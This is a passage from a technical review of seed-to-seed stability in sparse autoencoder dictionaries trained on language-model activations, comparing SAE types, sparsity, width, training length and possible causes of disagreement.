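| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
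| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, and the trade-off does appear between ReLU and TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. The ReLU SAE with 62 active latents has almost no unstable latents but explains 83.3% of the variance, while the TopK SAE with 64 active latents explains 89.2%.

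The trade-off is not strict, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explain 0.902 of the variance, yet JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents. ReLU is much more stable than TopK with 32 active latents and reconstructs nearly as well, but it uses 91 active latents to do so.

### Sparsity

In the TopK rows, every increase in $k$ improves reconstruction and makes the dictionary less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises.

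Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report the largest drop in stability as $k$ increases, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 1 billion tokens and three sets of initial weights for each $k$. They counted a latent as stable if both other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The share of stable latents was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

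Dead latents account for part of the collapse. At $k = 256$, 69% of latents never fired, compared with 0.2% and 1.4% at the two lower settings. About 16% of the live latents were stable, still far below the other two settings. Lim and colleagues also replaced the fixed cut-off of 0.7 with one calibrated to chance similarity at each $k$. This raised the share of matching latents at $k = 256$ to only 12.6% to 15%, compared with 65.7% to 83.5% at the lower settings. $k = 256$ is an extreme setting, because a code that uses 256 latents to describe a 512-dimensional activation is barely sparse.

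Too small a $k$ can also make dictionaries less consistent. *Position* tried six values from 20 to 640 and chose the one with the highest average matched cosine. This was 20, the lowest value tried, for Pythia 160M, but 80 for Gemma 2 2B, where 20 and 40 gave less consistent dictionaries. In synthetic data with 8 active directions per input, recovery of the true directions peaked at $k = 8$, falling steeply below that value and gently above it. With too few active latents, the SAE has to merge true directions or ignore some. The best $k$ therefore depends on how many directions the data combine, which nobody knows for a language model.

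### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less between seeds, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. The effect varies from layer to layer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three layers of each of three models, and the table gives results for the narrowest and widest. Its percentages for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ from those in the table of SAE types, so comparisons are reliable only within each table.

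| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
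| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

Quadrupling the width lowered the stable share in seven of the nine settings, and both exceptions were at layer 4. But the unstable share rose in only five. In GPT-2 at layer 7, both shares fell, so a larger share of latents reappeared in some runs but not others. The jump to 46.8% in Pythia at layer 7 is an outlier in the table.

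Some of the width effect may come from stopping training too early. Liu varied the width of SAEs for layer 21 of Pythia 410M from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly the number of dimensions they use). Runs had seemed to stop agreeing beyond a certain width, but with enough training this threshold disappeared, and all widths reached a mean maximum cosine between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random baseline. This doesn't refute the percentages above, because the share of latents above 0.7 can change while the average cosine stays the same. But comparing widths after a fixed amount of training may put wide dictionaries at a disadvantage.

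### Layer and model

Stability depends on depth as much as on width. In GPT-2 small, unstable latents made up 21.9% of the narrow dictionary at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. At this width, the unstable share also falls with depth in Gemma 2 2B, but not consistently in Pythia. For Pythia's MLP outputs, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

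They also report that smaller models tend to share more latents, with Llama 3.1 8B lowest at 30%. Other results don't show a steady decline with model size. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at the narrowest width, Gemma 2 2B had more stable latents than GPT-2 small or Pythia 160M at every layer tested, although it is more than ten times larger. Lim and colleagues found 64% stable latents in Pythia 70M, 67% in Pythia 160M and 56% in Pythia 410M at $k = 64$, but they trained the 410M model's SAEs on half as many tokens. Llama's dictionary was also very wide, so its low percentage may not be due to the size of the language model.

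### Reconstruction settles first

Longer training generally makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$, the share of stable latents rose along an S-shaped curve, from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. These percentages exclude latents that matched in only one of the two other runs.

The gains from longer training eventually shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK set-up for different lengths, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion. More training alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the remaining unstable latents.

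A flat loss curve is a poor sign that the dictionary has settled, because reconstruction stops improving much sooner. Liu shows this in the small transformer mentioned earlier, which does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the decoders of different TopK runs kept growing more similar for over 1,000 epochs.

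Early similarity can also overstate the lasting benefit of an intervention. When Liu reset dead latents during training, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resets.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same lag in language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

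| Training data | BatchTopK latents matching the reference | ReLU latents matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smallest budget. It can be scored by feeding the SAE's output back into the language model and measuring how much of its predictive performance the model keeps, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no better than setting the activations to zero. A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$ scored 0.979 after 5 million vectors, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 after 500 million.

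Even the small-budget latents were related to the reference. At 5 million vectors, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Most latents had a recognisable partner at a much smaller budget than they needed to point in nearly the same direction as that partner.

These percentages show that two SAEs can reconstruct almost equally well while sharing few latents under the strict rule. They don't estimate how closely two equally trained runs would agree, because the SAEs compared were trained on different amounts of data.

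### Are TopK or ReLU SAEs more consistent?

Published results conflict on how much of a dictionary reappears under another seed. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Gated SAEs also overlapped more than TopK. Like ReLU SAEs, they use an L1 penalty, but they compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which over 90% of latents in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 reappeared. The table of SAE types above shows the same pattern.

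*Position* reaches the opposite conclusion. It trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens, picked the most consistent setting for each, and compared the average cosine similarity between latents matched across seeds (PW-MCC). On layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, TopK scored 0.82, Gated 0.74 and ReLU 0.47. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK scored 0.79, Gated 0.70 and ReLU 0.57. JumpReLU was near the bottom on Pythia, at 0.49, but second-highest on Gemma, at 0.74.

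The paper supports its case for TopK with a theorem from dictionary learning. Suppose every input is an exact combination of $k$ dictionary directions, and no two different combinations of $k$ directions produce the same vector. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct the same suitable set of inputs must be identical apart from the order and scale of their directions. TopK suits the theorem because it fixes $k$.

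The guarantee does not apply to real SAEs, which never reconstruct perfectly. It also requires a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ inputs, which is about $10^{133}$ for the Pythia SAEs ($m = 16{,}384$, $k = 20$). One of the paper's own experiments shows that runs can agree with far less data. With 16 true directions, 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 inputs, but TopK scored 0.97 against the true directions with 50,000, while ReLU scored 0.63. Setting $k$ to the true number of active directions gave TopK some advantage.

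Different sources of randomness can't explain the conflict, because both groups varied only the initial weights. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose, in the public discussion of their paper, suggested dead latents as part of the explanation. This is plausible, because a dead latent keeps a roughly arbitrary direction, so its best match scores little better than chance, about 0.16 at the size of the Pythia SAEs. If about half of the dictionary were dead and the live ReLU latents matched as well as the TopK ones, at 0.82, the overall average would be 0.47. *Position* finds that its ReLU SAEs have many more latents that rarely or never fire, and that these lower the average.

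The ReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained must have had almost no dead latents with arbitrary directions, because such latents would count as unstable and only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents did. The reason may be that the training included an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

The two sides also measure agreement under different conditions, one comparing the SAE types at similar sparsity and the other comparing each type at its own best setting. For Gemma, the best TopK setting had 80 active latents, while the best ReLU setting was an L1 coefficient of 0.03. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with the same coefficient, layer and width but on different text, and about 378 latents were active per token. The ReLU SAE in the comparison was therefore probably much less sparse than the TopK one.

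On this evidence, ReLU SAEs with few dead latents reproduce more of their latents across seeds than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity, but they reconstruct their inputs less accurately. The advantage in reproducibility can disappear if many latents die. For coverage, agreement among live latents matters more than agreement over the whole dictionary, because dead latents can't detect concepts.

### Does the order of the data matter?

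Nearly all the percentages so far come from runs that used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes their dictionaries easier to match, and they leave open whether the latents they call stable would reappear if the data were reshuffled. If they are right, retraining an SAE with new initial weights and reshuffled data should produce less overlap than these studies report.

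The table shows what each study varied. For Li's vision SAEs, the percentages are the shares of sampled latents with a strong match.

| Study | SAEs | Initial weights | Training data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Pythia 160M and Llama 3.1 8B | varied | same order | 42% and 30%, strict rule |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, GPT-2 small | varied | same order | 75% on average, decoder only |
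| Lim and colleagues | TopK, $k = 64$, Pythia 70M | varied | same order | 64% in both other runs, decoder only |
| *Position* | TopK, Pythia 160M | varied | same order | average cosine of 0.82 |
| Li | ReLU, DINOv2 and SigLIP | varied | order varied | 20%, 52% and 79% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | probably the same | 50 million against 500 million vectors | 29%, strict rule |

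None of these studies isolates the effect of data order. Li varied data order together with the initial weights, and the spread from 20% to 79% across models and layers is too wide to reveal a separate effect. Noël trained SAEs from identical initial weights but changed other training choices along with data order, so the low agreement on top tokens reflects all the changes together.

The runs in the last row very likely started from the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched ReLU latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (1507, for example), which would be extremely unlikely with independent initial weights. Yet after 50 million vectors, more than half of the ReLU latents and about 70% of the BatchTopK latents still failed the strict match with the reference. A shared starting point is evidently not enough to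 produce the same dictionary when the training data differ, although these runs differed in the amount of data as well as the selection.

An archetypal SAE's final decoder can depend strongly on its initial one. When Brzozowski and Chung started two archetypal SAEs from identical decoders, the distance between the decoders stayed practically zero throughout training. With random starting points, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. But archetypal SAEs restrict where decoder directions can go, so an ordinary SAE may drift further from a shared start. Measuring the effect of data order directly would require training pairs of ordinary SAEs from the same initial weights on the same data in different orders.

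## Why do training runs end with different latents?

Two runs with the same data and settings minimise the same loss, so one might expect them to end with the same dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. It compares an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained on a random fraction of the sample, under four conditions:

- Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, preprocessing and sparsity rule.
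- As the sample grows, the average loss on it converges to the expected loss over all activations, uniformly over all settings of the weights.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All dictionaries that minimise the expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions apart from their order, and clearly different dictionaries are clearly worse.

If these hold, the distance between the two decoders,

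$$\min_{P}\,\lVert \bar D - \bar D' P\rVert_F,$$

shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and so does the distance between the encoders. Here $\bar D$ and $\bar D'$ contain the decoder directions scaled to length one, and $P$ reorders the columns. The proof is short. Both runs approach a minimiser of the expected loss, and the last condition leaves only one dictionary for them to approach.

The argument also applies to two runs that differ only in their seed, since they share the same objective and data. If they still learn different latents after plenty of data, either training stops short of the objective's minimum or several different dictionaries come about equally close to it, and there is evidence for both.

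When a concept's latent is missing from a new run, the new dictionary may not represent the concept at all, or it may represent it through a combination of other latents. Under the presence rule, the concept counts as absent in both cases.

### Local optima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss, which is non-convex and has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. They say they would have expected different optima to share more features than they found.

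The shuffling symmetry shows that the loss is non-convex. With a convex loss, the average of equally good solutions is at least as good as each of them. All $m!$ orderings of a trained SAE are equally good, but averaging them gives every latent the same weights, which leaves the dictionary with only one direction. Runs learn different latents only if they reach optima that aren't reorderings of each other.

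*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows that training can end far from the best solution. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs from independent initial weights on synthetic data with nested features, where one feature tends to occur together with another. For two nested features, the best solution of the exact sparse-coding problem merges them, but none of the 200 runs merged features or recovered the full set of true ones. Every run reconstructed its inputs almost perfectly, but the median cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. These dictionaries still expressed the features, but spread them over several latents.

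Unfinished training may explain part of the disagreement. Liu found that decoders keep growing more similar long after reconstruction has stopped improving, which suggests that the loss is nearly flat in the directions that separate the runs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8% in the longest runs of Gerasimov and colleagues.

TopK adds a discontinuity. When the scores of the latents ranked $k$ and $k+1$ cross, one drops out of the code and the other enters at full strength. The gradient doesn't account for these swaps, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the selection unchanged on almost every input. On each input, only the selected latents receive a training signal from the reconstruction error, so even a small advantage in the initial weights could grow during training.

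But the discontinuity alone doesn't explain much, because JumpReLU SAEs also have one, at each latent's threshold, and far fewer of their latents were unstable than in TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues instead suspect that the hard limit on the number of active latents causes the instability, since TopK and BatchTopK apply that limit differently but gave nearly identical results.

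If $k$ is too small, even perfect optimisation wouldn't lead to the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for mutually perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more than $k$ of them, the dictionary with one latent per feature is not a local minimum of the expected error. Mixing a little of one feature into another's latent lowers the error, because when the limit of $k$ keeps the first feature's latent from firing, the other latent can partly reconstruct that feature. The true dictionary therefore can't be the common endpoint of training runs, but this doesn't show that runs disagree, since all of them could in principle mix features in the same way.

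### Several bases for the same region

Even with perfect optimisation, the data may not determine a unique set of directions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that two models with different concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations. A standard case is easy to check. Suppose the activations are $x = Gc$, where the concept values $c$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Then $x$ has covariance $GG^{\top}$. Replacing $G$ with $GR$, for any rotation $R$, gives

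$$GR\,(GR)^{\top} = GRR^{\top}G^{\top} = GG^{\top},$$

so the distribution stays the same although every concept direction has changed. No amount of data could tell the two apart.

Sparsity usually helps, because inputs in which only a few features are active reveal where those features point. The clue is weaker when many features share a few dimensions, and Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents often come from such regions. They measured how many dimensions a set of latents occupies by its effective rank,

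$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions. If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. These are the averages over their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, for sets of equal size:

| Reappearance probability | Share of the 768 dimensions | Effective rank |
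|---|---|---|
| at most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| at most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| at least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| at least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

They then tested whether unstable latents occupy the same region in every run. They took the $r$ leading singular directions of the unstable latents in run $a$, projected the unstable latents of another run $s$ onto them, and calculated how much squared length was left:

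$$\frac{\lVert P^{(a)}_r X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ contains the unstable decoder directions of run $s$, and $P^{(a)}_r$ is the projection. Directions from another run captured almost as much as the run's own leading directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues got similar results with a simple classifier, which they trained to pick out the unstable latents in one run from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score was about 0.7, and hardly changed when they applied the classifier to another run. Calling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable latents are found in much the same part of the space in each run, although individually they point in different directions.

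The region is large, however. A random subspace with 500 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of a vector's squared length on average, so overlap between runs is only informative when $r$ is much smaller than 500. Runs could also learn very different latents within a region this large. Two random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a different choice of basis would leave almost no latents with a match above 0.7.

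Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether crowding alone can make latents unstable by training TopK SAEs with different seeds on synthetic 32-dimensional activations. Each activation was the sum of eight directions from a known set of 100, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in the same plane. The SAEs recovered the generic directions almost perfectly, and the latents for them reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the crowded directions reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, though the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

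Assuming the usual cut-off of 0.7, rotation within the plane can't by itself explain such a low figure. If four latents were spaced evenly around the plane, every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of a latent (a cosine of 0.71). The learned latents must therefore be unevenly spaced or point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in some of the other 80 directions.

The activations still contained the crowded features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs with one crowded feature $g$ on which exactly one unstable latent fired. If the SAE has the generic features right and adds a wrong direction $\hat g$ in place of $g$, then

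$$x - \hat{x} + \hat{g} \approx g.$$

Clustering these corrected vectors gave directions much closer to the true ones. But putting these directions into the decoder, freezing them and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance. The reconstruction objective therefore did little to push the SAE toward the true directions.

In this account, another dictionary still covers the region but may have no latent for a particular concept in it. That dictionary expresses the concept differently, so a test that allows only one latent can miss it. Crowding alone was enough to cause instability in the synthetic model, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

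### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may have no single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plots activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week. The activations lie along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards that of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use this structure.

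An SAE can represent a curve by using the same small group of latents for every point, with activations that vary along it, or by tiling it with latents that each respond to one stretch. In synthetic data made from known manifolds, the outcome depended on sparsity. With few active latents, the SAE split each manifold among unrelated groups of latents. With around four, a compact group captured the manifold best, and with more, the SAE spread it over many redundant latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix the two strategies.

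Dictionaries may be unstable because many bases or tilings can represent the same curve equally well. Suppose hues are spread evenly around a circle and seven latents each cover one seventh of it. Rotating all seven by half a step gives an equally good tiling. Each latent moves by 25.7 degrees, so its cosine similarity with its old direction is 0.90, and it counts as shared. But a latent that detected "green" perfectly now covers half of the greens and an equal stretch of the next hue, so its F1 score falls from 1 to 0.5.

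Every run that reconstructs a concept's curve well keeps the information about that concept. Runs differ in where one latent's stretch of the curve ends and the next begins, so a listed value such as "green" may have a good detector in one run and none in another. We can't tell from the geometry how much of the measured disagreement between runs comes from such curves.

### Many concepts, most of them rare

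A dictionary can also lack a concept entirely, for instance because it has too few latents. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs with strength $a$, and is perpendicular to all the others. Leaving it out adds about $p\,a^2$ to the expected squared error. If ten such features have the same $p\,a^2$ and there is room for eight, there are $\binom{10}{8} = 45$ equally good dictionaries, and which two features a run leaves out depends only on chance.

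If this were the main cause, wider dictionaries should agree more across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they did at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, but in their other settings the widest dictionary had a smaller share of stable latents than the narrowest.

Wider dictionaries also have to learn rarer features, and these are hard to learn even when there are enough latents. Choi and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations in 768 dimensions, each combining 60 true directions on average. They varied the number of directions and how unequal their frequencies were. The direction with frequency rank $r$ was active with probability proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the Zipf exponent. With $\beta = 0$ all directions are equally common, and larger values make a few directions very common and many rare.

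The table gives the average cosine between the true directions and the latents matched to them one-to-one.

| SAE | Zipf exponent | 3,072 directions | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| ReLU | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| ReLU | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 0 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
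| TopK | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| TopK | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The lowest scores are only slightly above 0.14, which is roughly what a direction's nearest neighbour would score in a random dictionary of this size. In those settings, most of the true directions have no latent pointing anywhere near them. The SAEs apparently got wider as the number of true directions grew, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain the missing directions.

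One likely reason is that each direction appears in fewer examples. Choi and colleagues generated a million activations per setting. With 3,072 equally common directions, each is active in about 19,500 of them. With 12,288 directions whose frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the rarest is active in about 490.

With 9,216 or 12,288 directions, though, TopK recovers them better when their frequencies have a long tail than when they are equal. Perhaps a long tail lets the SAE at least learn the common directions. The scores are averages, so they don't show which directions the SAEs failed to recover.

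Runs with different seeds tended to agree less in settings where they recovered the true directions poorly, with a correlation of 0.90 between recovery and agreement across methods and settings. ConSDL, a training method that computes the best code for each input separately, recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 settings. The data therefore contained the information needed for recovery, and the failures of ordinary SAEs in this experiment come from how they are trained. Whether real activations resemble the easy settings or the hard ones is unknown.

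### Splitting and absorption

Concepts vary in generality, and an SAE can divide them up in more than one way. Leask and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued that latents are not canonical units of analysis, because the features an SAE learns change with its width. One latent in a small dictionary may become several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which is called splitting. Leask and colleagues also broke latents down further by training a second SAE on them. If no level of detail is the right one, two runs could learn the same concept at different levels.

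In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature, because a more specific latent already represents that feature there. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the latent for "lion" already adds the direction for the initial letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduces this in a small synthetic example, where a general feature $f_0$ is active on 40% of inputs, and a specific feature $f_1$ is active on 60% of those and never without $f_0$. Even a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, learned the absorbed solution, because that solution needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction.

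Suppose the two features are perpendicular and equally strong. With one latent per feature, an average of $0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64$ latents are active per input. With absorption, one latent represents $f_0$ alone and the other represents $f_0 + f_1$. Only one fires at a time, which reduces the average to 0.4.

The latent for the general concept $f_0$ alone now detects only 40% of the occurrences of $f_0$, for an F1 score of 0.57. The combined latent detects the other 60%, for an F1 score of 0.75. With an F1 cut-off of 0.8, $f_0$ counts as not covered, although the two latents together detect it perfectly. Matching latents by decoder direction could miss the change entirely, because the combined latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $f_1$ and so still counts as a match for a pure $f_1$ latent from another run.

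Paulo and Belrose nevertheless doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption becomes more common with fewer active latents and with longer training, but both make runs agree more. Only width fits the hypothesis, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap between runs. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but these were trained on MLP outputs, and the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

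Results from Ghosh and colleagues are also good evidence that absorption doesn't drive the changes in overlap between settings. Their SAEs matched the reference dictionary more closely as the amount of data grew, while absorption showed no consistent trend. Absorption could still account for a constant part of the disagreement.

Splitting also seems too rare in TopK SAEs to explain much of their instability. Choi and colleagues measured how many latents in a small dictionary had at least two counterparts in one four times as wide. Depending on the model, 12% to 37% of ReLU latents did, compared with a much smaller share of TopK latents, even though TopK SAEs are often less stable than ReLU SAEs. But the study included only latents that agreed across seeds, so splitting may be more common among the unstable ones.

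### Massive activations

Massive activations are the clearest case of one signal that can be decomposed in many ways. They are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Because of them, a single direction $v$, the first principal component, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

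An SAE can reconstruct an amount $c$ of this direction with one latent that points along $v$. It can also use two latents that point away from $v$ at an angle $\varphi$, on opposite sides:

$$c\,v = \frac{c}{2\cos\varphi}\,(\cos\varphi\,v + \sin\varphi\,u) + \frac{c}{2\cos\varphi}\,(\cos\varphi\,v - \sin\varphi\,u).$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so the loss is the same for every choice of $u$ and $\varphi$, as long as both latents fit within $k$.

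Trained SAEs use such combinations. Each dictionary contained between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with $v$, and at most 2.6% of these had a counterpart in another run. The cancellation also occurs in trained SAEs. In four of the models, removing only the part of an important latent's contribution that was perpendicular to $v$ did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing all of it.

Changing the loss or the starting point can make more latents reappear across training runs. Two latents at an angle $\varphi$ to $v$ need a total activation of $c/\cos\varphi$, while a single latent along $v$ needs only $c$, so an L1 penalty should favour latents that point along $v$. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In a separate experiment, starting a single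 latent along $v$ raised the share from 5.5% to 68%, although reconstruction got slightly worse. Doubling the width did not reduce the number of partly aligned latents.

However, the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to 1,307 per run with the penalty, so it did not simply replace the combinations with one latent. But 72% of these partly aligned latents now had a counterpart in another run. A penalty on activation size may thus help runs learn matching latents by giving some of the many possible decompositions a lower loss than others. This could also partly explain why ReLU SAEs, which have such a penalty, are more stable than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

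Massive activations explain only a small part of the overall disagreement, because the latents involved make up about 1% of a dictionary. Even when the dominant direction was handled separately, only 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared. Every run captures the direction itself, since the SAEs reconstruct it almost exactly. But in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active at the affected tokens were at least slightly aligned with $v$, which may leave little room to represent other concepts there.

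### Different codes from the same directions

Runs could disagree even if their decoders were identical. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and also $d_3 = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

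$$d_1 + d_2 = \sqrt{2}\,d_3,$$

so one encoder can activate the first two latents on this input while another activates only the third. A concept along $d_1$ would have a reliable detector in one run and an unreliable one in the other, and comparing decoder directions would show no difference.

Their conditions for nearly unique codes rule this out. The SAE has to reconstruct well, the data have to sample the activation space densely, and latents have to occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together. The directions used together must also be distinct enough that the reconstruction has nearly the same length as the code:

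$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

for some small $\delta$. The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of $k$ latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the latents active on any two inputs that actually occur, taken together, so that researchers can measure it in a trained SAE. The example above violates it when these inputs activate all three latents between them, because the code $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$ has length 2 but its reconstruction is zero.

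## Which latents reappear, and which do not?

### How often they fire

On average, latents that fire rarely are less likely to reappear, as one would expect given that rare features give an SAE fewer examples to learn from. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. The stable group also includes more latents with very large activations.

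*Position* reports that in a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M, the average cosine similarity between latents and their Hungarian matches in another run changes steadily with how often the latents fire. The table gives this average for latents grouped by firing frequency.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
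| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The spread within most rows is larger than the difference between neighbouring rows, so frequency is a poor guide to any individual latent.

The paper's synthetic experiments suggest why common features do better. An SAE with 80 latents was trained on 800 features in ten clusters of unequal frequency. The number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. Rare clusters had far fewer latents than features, and the SAE recovered their features less well.

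Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relation between how often a latent fires and whether it reappears. They counted how often each latent in one run fired over 10 million tokens and compared this with its average cosine similarity to its matches in the eight other runs. The latents that fired least had no counterpart in any other run, and those that fired most had one in all eight. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents shared by every run, and frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

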